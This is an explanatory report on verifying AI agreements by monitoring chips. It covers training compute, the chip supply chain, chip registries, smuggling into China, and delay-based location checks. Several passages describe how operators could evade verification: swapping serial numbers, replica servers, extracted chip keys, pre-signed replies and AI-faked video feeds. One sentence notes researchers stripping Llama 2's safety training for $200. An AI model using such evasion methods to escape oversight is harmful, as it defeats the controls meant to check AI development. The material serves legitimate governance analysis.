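# Verifying AI development by monitoring chips, and what it means for state security

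## How AI training uses networked chips

Monitoring AI chips is a proposed way of checking whether states and companies keep agreements about artificial intelligence. Developers train the largest AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips joined by fast networks. An agreement to limit or supervise that training could rely on knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. How well this might work depends on what the chips calculate during training, why so many have to work together, and how long the job takes.

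An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, which are single operations on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" means computing power, either as a stock of chips or as an amount of calculation done. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its data sheet lists a top speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, but the chip can reach that speed only with a shortcut for tables with many zeros. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists half that speed, 989 trillion FLOP/s, for ordinary tables, and most calculations round this to 10¹⁵.

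A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers, and it does not change the parameters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk, points out in its *Summary* of verification methods (2026) that most chips that do inference can also train. If an operator claims to use a building full of chips only for inference, the type of chip is therefore usually not enough to confirm the claim.

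Training and inference also overlap. After the main phase of training, called pre-training, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the successful attempts. Producing these attempts is inference, even though it happens during a training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a reinforcement learning phase in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

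### Why a model needs many chips

Training takes much more memory than the parameters alone. For each parameter, the chip also stores running averages used to adjust it. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives a total of ten bytes per parameter in a common set-up. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could train a model of at most eight billion parameters.

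Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is now an old model but unusually well documented. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on up to 16,384 H100 chips. At ten bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 51 chips. Time is a harder limit than memory, because pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed about three thousand years.

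Inference with the same model can run on far fewer chips. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on two ordinary servers of eight chips each. A company with millions of users runs many such groups of chips at once, but there is little need for the groups to exchange data with each other, whereas in training all the chips work on one calculation.

Meta's team divided that calculation in several ways at once. Eight chips in one server split the tables of each layer of the model among them (tensor parallelism). Sixteen servers each held a different run of layers, and each passed its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). These 128 chips together held one copy of the model. At full scale, 128 copies worked on different text at the same time (data parallelism), using all 16,384 chips. For very long documents, the team also cut the text into segments and spread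 those over chips.

### One training step

Training repeats one step many times; the schedule for Llama 3 allowed for 1.2 million repetitions. Each step starts with a batch of text, which was about 16 million tokens for most of that run. The batch is divided equally among the copies of the model.

In the forward pass, each copy of the model runs its share of the data through the layers from first to last and predicts each next token. The errors in those predictions add up to one score, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would have raised or lowered the loss.

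At this point the copies have different gradients, because each has processed different text. If every copy adjusted its parameters by its own gradients, the 128 copies would become 128 different models. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the chips can run their forward and backward passes independently but have to share gradient information before the parameters change. So the chips exchange their gradients and combine them, an operation engineers call an all-reduce. Every copy then makes the same small adjustment to its parameters, which makes the copies identical again, and the next batch can start.

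In the Llama 3 arrangement, each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters. By a rough count, in each exchange a chip sent about 13 gigabytes of gradients, at four bytes each, and received about 6 gigabytes of updated parameters, at two bytes each. Meta's links between servers carried 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second per chip, so the exchange would need about 0.4 seconds. The whole training step lasted about six seconds, based on the team's figures for batch size and chip speed. Over a one-gigabit office internet line, the same exchange would take two and a half minutes, and the chips would be idle more than nine-tenths of the time.

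Engineers call the links that carry this data the interconnect, and they call a set of chips joined this way a cluster. The eight chips that share a layer within one copy of the model need even faster links, because they must combine results within every layer. Meta kept those eight in one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connection moves 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Newer clusters improve both kinds of link. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips, where NVLink joins groups of 72 and each chip has 800 gigabits a second for traffic between servers.

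Adding chips does not relieve the pressure. Split a batch over twice as many copies and each has half as much to calculate, but the gradients it must exchange are as large as before, because there is still one for every parameter. How To Scale Your Model turns this into a condition for keeping the chips busy under plain data parallelism:

B / X > S / W

Here B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips, S the speed of one chip in FLOP/s and W the bandwidth of its links in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p AI chip, the right-hand side is about 2,550 tokens per chip when the traffic uses one of the chip's three sets of links. If the links were a hundred times slower, it would be 255,000, and a batch of 16 million tokens would keep only about 60 chips busy. A developer could enlarge the batch, but beyond some size the extra text improves each update less and less. Conventional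 large-scale training therefore needs fast links between chips, though researchers are working on low-communication methods in which groups of chips rarely exchange data.

### The rhythm of training

In ordinary synchronous training, no chip can begin the next step until all the chips have finished exchanging results, so they all wait for the slowest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that one slow chip could slow down thousands of others and that a single failure might force the whole job to restart. It counts 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, most of them caused by faulty hardware.

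The waiting also makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. Chips draw close to full power while they calculate and less while they exchange data, and they all switch at the same time because none can continue until the exchange finishes, as *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports measurements of eight H100 servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which power followed a regular square wave and dipped on all the servers at once. At Meta's scale, the swings reached tens of megawatts.

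Published figures differ on how deep and how frequent the dips are. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. In the simulated data centre used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the dips come about once a second and average about 30% of peak power. These figures can both be right, because the pattern varies with the model, the batch, the network and how the work is divided among the chips. Inference has no regular rhythm in the same simulation, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

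Operators can also smooth out the pulses that training creates in a site's power draw, and they have a legitimate reason to, because sudden swings threaten the electricity grid. Ardestani and colleagues had the chips run dummy calculations during the gaps between pulses. This removed the pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%.

### How much compute, and how long

A standard estimate gives the compute for a training run from two numbers:

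C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes 4 because it involves twice as much matrix multiplication. Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

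The estimate is rough, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a realistic range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token. Pre-training it on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the Llama 3 figure, even though it has four times as many parameters. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute.

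The same quantity can be approached from the hardware, as the number of chips times their speed times the share of that speed they achieve (the utilisation) times the length of the run. Take 25,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s

At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Some laws and proposed agreements set their compute thresholds in this range. This is a large run, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

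Utilisation is the least certain figure in this calculation. Meta's team achieved 38–43% with Llama 3, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only 21% in steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. At that rate, the run would take 220 days instead of 116. The number and type of chips matter more. With 2,500 H100s instead of 25,000, the run would last over three years. Ardestani and colleagues put the training performance of a GB200, at the power setting they planned for, at 2.4 times that of an H100, so their 83,000 chips are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could finish the run in about two weeks.

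### What verification has to do

Verification means gathering evidence that a party keeps a commitment when others do not trust its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules, and covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, the scale given by the calculations above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) contrasts verification with reliance on goodwill. The party that runs the chips is the operator, and the party that checks its compliance is the verifier.

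Verifiers need not observe a violation directly. Baker and colleagues note that a party that refuses to cooperate could be presumed to be in breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. They also distinguish verifying compliance with a rule from judging whether the rule is any good. A verifier might establish beyond doubt that a training run stayed below a given number of operations, and the model could still be dangerous.

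Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s and promises to use them only for inference. The verifier has to confirm that all 100,000 exist and remain where the operator reported them. It also has to look for undeclared chips, because another 25,000 in a hidden building could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. Finally, it has to check what the declared chips are doing, because the operator could secretly switch a quarter of them to training and complete the same run in the same time.

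Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into nearly the same tasks: tracking new chips, detecting hidden capacity, and preventing violations inside monitored facilities. MIRI's summary also includes determining what the trained models can do, which requires testing the models themselves. Success at one task can make another easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, the search for hidden capacity has to cover only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

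## Why verification proposals start with chips

Detailed proposals for AI agreements focus on chips, although an agreement could restrict something else. Training a model also takes data, algorithms and skilled researchers, and it produces a file of parameters that anyone who holds it can copy. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, all of which would track chip production, keep a register of chip locations, or both. Only two would monitor where AI researchers work. The comparison is biased towards this result because it covers agreements that rely on controlling hardware, but equally detailed proposals that don't are hard to find.

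*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual justification for starting with chips. It argues that four properties set compute apart: detectability (outsiders can detect it), excludability (its holder can deny it to others), quantifiability (anyone with access can count it) and supply-chain concentration (very few companies produce it).

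### Compute against the alternatives

Large-scale training needs a building that is hard to overlook. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a big AI cluster drew tens of megawatts, and its owner needed permits, a grid connection and industrial cooling. Clusters have grown several times larger since. Training data, by contrast, fit on a shelf of disks, and an algorithm fits in a short document. But an operator could still hide chips underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are calculating.

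Chips differ from information most in their excludability. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use its capacity while one user occupies it. Copying a data set or an algorithm costs almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A trained model is just as hard to recall once its developer publishes the parameters or a thief takes them. Since a copy of even a large model can run on a couple of servers, enforcing a rule that applied only to the use of models would require finding those servers among millions of ordinary ones.

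However, most developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so they don't physically control the chips they use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could evade location-based checks by renting in another country.

Inspectors can also count chips, and a data sheet gives the speed, memory and bandwidth of each. Researchers are harder to measure and to restrict. Citation counts are a poor guide to what a scientist could contribute to a training run, and in most countries the state may not restrict whom researchers work with or what they think about. Data fall in between, because a developer can count tokens but their value depends on the quality of the text.

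Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to training, and the model that results, on each property. Only compute gets a high mark for excludability. Their ratings on the other three are:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

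These are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs especially large amounts of compute, biases the comparison towards compute. The trained model's high mark for concentration also suggests the alternative of watching the few companies able to build the best models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts their number at five to ten. Watching them may be enough for a government supervising its own industry. It would miss a model that a rival state trained in a secret laboratory, though that laboratory would still need chips.

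### From lithography machine to server

Chip production starts with a machine that uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can make patterns nearly as fine by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower and more expensive.

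A chip factory, or fab, prints wafers to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Nvidia designs its dies, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes TSMC as also dominant in 3-nanometre manufacturing, ahead of Samsung and Intel.

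A logic die also needs a fast supply of data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides by stacking memory dies. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI explains that this is needed because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield. But TrendForce lists overflow orders going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel, so the number of packaging sites an inspector would have to cover is already rising.

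Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packaged chips into servers, which buyers install in data centres. The chips are more spread out from this point on. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Even when the owner is known, it is not always clear which building the chips are in.

AI chips are easiest to count at a production step that handles little else. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. An inspector at a logic fab would have to pick out AI dies from among many more parts for phones and computers. On a CoWoS line, most finished packages are AI chips, so counting packages comes close to counting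 AI chips.

Chip counts can be checked against memory shipments. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips carries eight HBM stacks, so if memory makers ship eight million stacks for Blackwell, about a million chips should come off the packaging line. A large shortfall would suggest that someone was packaging chips elsewhere. Counting EUV machines is a much looser check, because it gives only an upper limit on how many advanced wafers the fabs could print.

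### Chips made in China

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this supply chain may not stay so concentrated, and that US export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the concentration something that chip-based schemes depend on but their designers cannot control.

China's production of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer, will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined rated computing speed would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make half a million chips in 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

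Both companies depend on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for logic dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. SMIC works without EUV machines. JP Morgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with three months for similar technology at TSMC. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

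Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM, another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The last figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

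A small share of the world's chip output can still provide a large amount of compute. Nominally, 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 35 clusters, each large enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months. The real number would be lower, because Huawei's software is less mature and half of the chips are a version designed for inference, but even a fifth of that total would be seven clusters. An inspectorate that counted chips only at TSMC would miss Huawei's chips, and one that counted HBM stacks would miss the half of Huawei's production that uses other memory. Chinese buyers are also turning to domestic suppliers. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market.

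Supporters of chip monitoring can reply that a Chinese factory is no harder to inspect than a Taiwanese one if China is a party to the agreement. Inspectors could count chips at SMIC, at the memory maker CXMT and at the packaging plants that serve Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten would also require any fab that inspectors cannot track to stop production. They think a secret fab for leading AI chips is infeasible today because such a plant is too large and complex to hide, but that one would become more feasible if breaking the agreement took less compute.

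The reply is sound, but it assumes that China consents. A concentrated chip supply chain helps an agreement in two ways. It keeps the number of sites to inspect small, which would still be true if the list included a dozen Chinese plants. It also gives the countries that host ASML, TSMC and the memory makers leverage over other states, because they can refuse to supply any state that rejects inspection. That leverage shrinks as China becomes able to make more of its own chips.

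Leverage matters most for plans to build checks into the chips themselves, because somebody has to make the manufacturers include them. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are also the least developed. Drawing on earlier work, Ansari estimates that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and 2034 at the latest. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will remain well behind Nvidia, but its forecast ends in 2030. Ansari doesn't say when the window for using this leverage will close, and expert estimates of the engineering time presented to the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years to never. Counting packages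 in a factory needs no new chip design and could start much sooner.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even an accurate count of chips can be a poor guide to what governments worry about, which is what a model can do, because it measures only computing capacity. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts at that task with less than 10²³ operations of training, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues give this example and also cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and $200. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, concludes that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

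Belfield accepts that rules tied directly to dangerous capabilities would be better, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. They know the approximate compute beforehand because they have to reserve the chips. A compute threshold can therefore identify the training runs that should have a risk assessment in advance and tests during training. In 2024, Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out runs above the threshold, once or twice a year each.

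Governments have used thresholds in this way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help in designing weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Applying a separate threshold to biological models requires knowing what data a model is trained on, which a count of chips does not reveal.

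Testing the models that cross a compute threshold only partly answers the objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger. The tests can clear a harmless model at modest cost, but nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues admit that controls on compute cannot reliably reach small specialised models, which need other rules. They add that the most capable models of any given year still take the most compute, even as matching last year's abilities takes less. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If the fear is that one state will gain a decisive lead, the largest training runs are the right ones to watch. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous however many better models exist, and the compute needed to train it will keep falling.

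### Chips and fissile material

Many proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track uranium and plutonium around the world. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium in detail. Both are slow and expensive, and both can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, rather than to the uranium itself, and data centres to enrichment plants.

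Chip production is more concentrated than the production of nuclear equipment, so chips look easier to control in that respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, restricts trade in equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary uses. Belfield notes that each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in chip production have one to three.

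In other respects, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick them up, and inspectors can use the emissions to identify a sample's exact composition. A switched-off AI chip emits nothing distinctive, and a crate of AI servers looks like any other crate of servers.

Chips are also an ordinary commercial product. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and buyers use them openly for chatbots, search engines, medical research and much else. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few civilian uses, so an unexplained stock of either is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Unexplained AI chips are weaker evidence of a violation, because they might belong to a start-up that made a paperwork error. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would therefore have to check how people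 use the chips, while nuclear inspectors often need to check only who has the material.

Chips also lose their value within years, unlike plutonium. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a state that hid some in 1970 could still build a bomb with it. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has the computing speed of about four H100s, which date from 2022. A hidden stock of H100s therefore becomes less and less useful for competing with the newest clusters, which helps an agreement meant to stop any party from racing ahead. This helps much less when an agreement sets a fixed limit, because old chips that still work can complete a forbidden run as fast as they ever could.

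The nuclear parallel is weakest once training is finished. Knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without fissile material, which is why controlling the material has worked as well as it has. A file of trained parameters, by contrast, is the finished product, and anyone who steals or downloads it needs only enough chips to run the model. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run a week after it ends, they can seize every chip in the building, but the model may already be running somewhere else.

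## Tracking chips from factory to data centre

Counting chips at the packaging line shows how many are made, but an agreement also depends on knowing where they go. Many proposals would track them with a chip registry, a database that lists every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China but has no such central registry. Its efforts to enforce those restrictions are the best available evidence of how tracking works in practice and how smugglers evade it.

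### What a registry would record

The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number. Advanced AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which they can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The manufacturer would enter the serial number and public key in the registry before the chip left the factory.

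Every later change of owner needs its own entry. If the seller and the buyer both have to report a sale, the chip can stay registered to the seller until the buyer confirms receipt, so someone is always responsible for a missing chip. The final buyer declares the building where the chip will run and reports any later move.

Inspectors then compare these declarations with the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this could work for US export controls. The operator submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks, and the inspectors visit and read the numbers on a random sample of chips. The sample can be small if the violation is large. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 declared chips have gone elsewhere. A check of 20 chips has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are missing,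 the inspectors need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding one.

The check is only as accurate as the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has records of what companies have shipped over time, rather than what a building contains today. BIS requires regular inventory reports only from certain data centres it has approved in advance.

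The last entry is proof of destruction. Without it, an operator could report a working chip as scrapped and move it to a secret site. Some chips do fail, and in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, operators would legitimately write off some 90,000 of the world's 20 million leading AI chips each year. The same number of working chips, falsely reported as scrapped, would be enough to fill three clusters of 25,000. A strict registry would therefore require operators to hand over dead chips or crush them in front of an inspector. Even then, a chip that no longer powers up cannot produce a cryptographic signature, so the inspector has to rely on its markings, which are the easiest part to fake.

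### Where the chain of custody breaks

Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, or through distributors that supply small, scattered resellers. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have reason to know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Sales records can also be false, because sellers can forge documents and buyers can use shell companies to hide their identities.

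Comparing the number of chips a company imported with the number at its sites can reveal some of the losses. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. A registry would have exposed the discrepancy automatically, though the discrepancy does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China. Customs statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

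Smugglers have also prepared for inspections. A 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, quoted in Gregory Allen's written testimony to a US House committee, found that smugglers warned of a visit had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged a more elaborate deception when they indicted three men affiliated with Supermicro. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the men set up non-working replicas of servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

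Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip confirm its identity with a signature from its key, which a replica cannot produce. They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, too little time to bring them back from another country. Neither method covers chips in transit, which are switched off in crates. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) reports that US authorities have followed some of those by hiding tracking devices in server shipments they considered high-risk.

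### How many chips smugglers have moved

More than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with a co-author of a chip-tracking report published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner does not name the source of the estimate, but it is probably Epoch AI, whose central estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million.

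Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One model starts from indictments and press investigations, adjusts down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and adjusts up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, and the second gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

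The closeness of the two results is only mildly reassuring, because both models depend on a guess about how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, a range that by itself allows an eightfold difference in the estimate. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions, and most of the allegations on the list remain unproven in court. An earlier estimate, in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), was just as wide, at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

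Even the low end matters for an AI agreement, because 290,000 H100-equivalents would fill 11 clusters of 25,000 H100s.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Inspectors can visit only occasionally, so several proposals would have chips provide evidence of their own location. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to reply over the internet.

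A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the registry. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (round-trip time × speed of light) / 2

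The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 6 milliseconds:

(0.006 s × 300,000 km/s) / 2 = 900 km

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Shanghai or anywhere else on the Chinese mainland.

The chip could still be in Singapore, in Kuala Lumpur or on most of Sumatra. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. If a chip next door to the landmark took 30 milliseconds to reply over a congested network, the calculation would place it within 4,500 km, a range that includes Shanghai. A slow reply therefore neither proves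 smuggling nor rules it out.

Using more landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles, but it does not give an address. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To draw a circle that small, a landmark would have to receive the reply within about a fifth of a millisecond. This is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a declared data centre from a secret one across town, which a verifier of an AI agreement might need to do. The location also does not show who is renting the chip.

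An operator can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but making it seem closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast links could do this. They could fool a system that converts typical internet delays into distances, but not one that uses the speed of light as the upper limit on signal speed. The drawback of the second system is that it gives a larger circle in which the chip could be.

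The secret key is the weaker point. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign on the chip's behalf and answer within a millisecond or two. A thief could do the same with a copy of the key kept by the manufacturer. If the landmark's numbers are predictable, an operator could also have the chip sign its answers in advance and store them on a computer in Singapore. Each chip therefore needs its own key that nobody can read out. The key must also sit inside the processor, because an operator could unplug a separate security module and leave it behind in Singapore.

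Existing chips may not meet this standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the H100 appears to be protected against someone reinstalling older, flawed firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. But it says this protection is probably too weak for the purpose, so verifiers might need new chips. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. That would be enough if inspectors could examine the chips afterwards, but they could not examine a chip in a secret building in Shanghai.

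A smuggler may not need to attack the key, because a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet sends no reply. The registry would then list an unresponsive chip in Malaysia, and someone would have to visit the site to find out whether the chip had been smuggled, had failed, was in a warehouse or was on a network that its owner had isolated for security.

### Timing compared with inspection

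CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed comparison of ways to locate exported chips. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner's interview, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing chips in for examination and inventory software fell short on security.

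Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to two of the rejected methods. They rate random return requests as highly effective, the same rating they give on-site inspections, and video inspections as moderately effective. But they describe weaknesses that make CSET's stricter view plausible. An owner could send in a different chip with a swapped serial number, and AI software could replace a live camera feed with a fake one. Their suggested remedies include making unscripted requests to the staff during a video call and using laser scanners to detect movement around the racks. These make cheating harder, though each adds equipment that the verifier has to protect.

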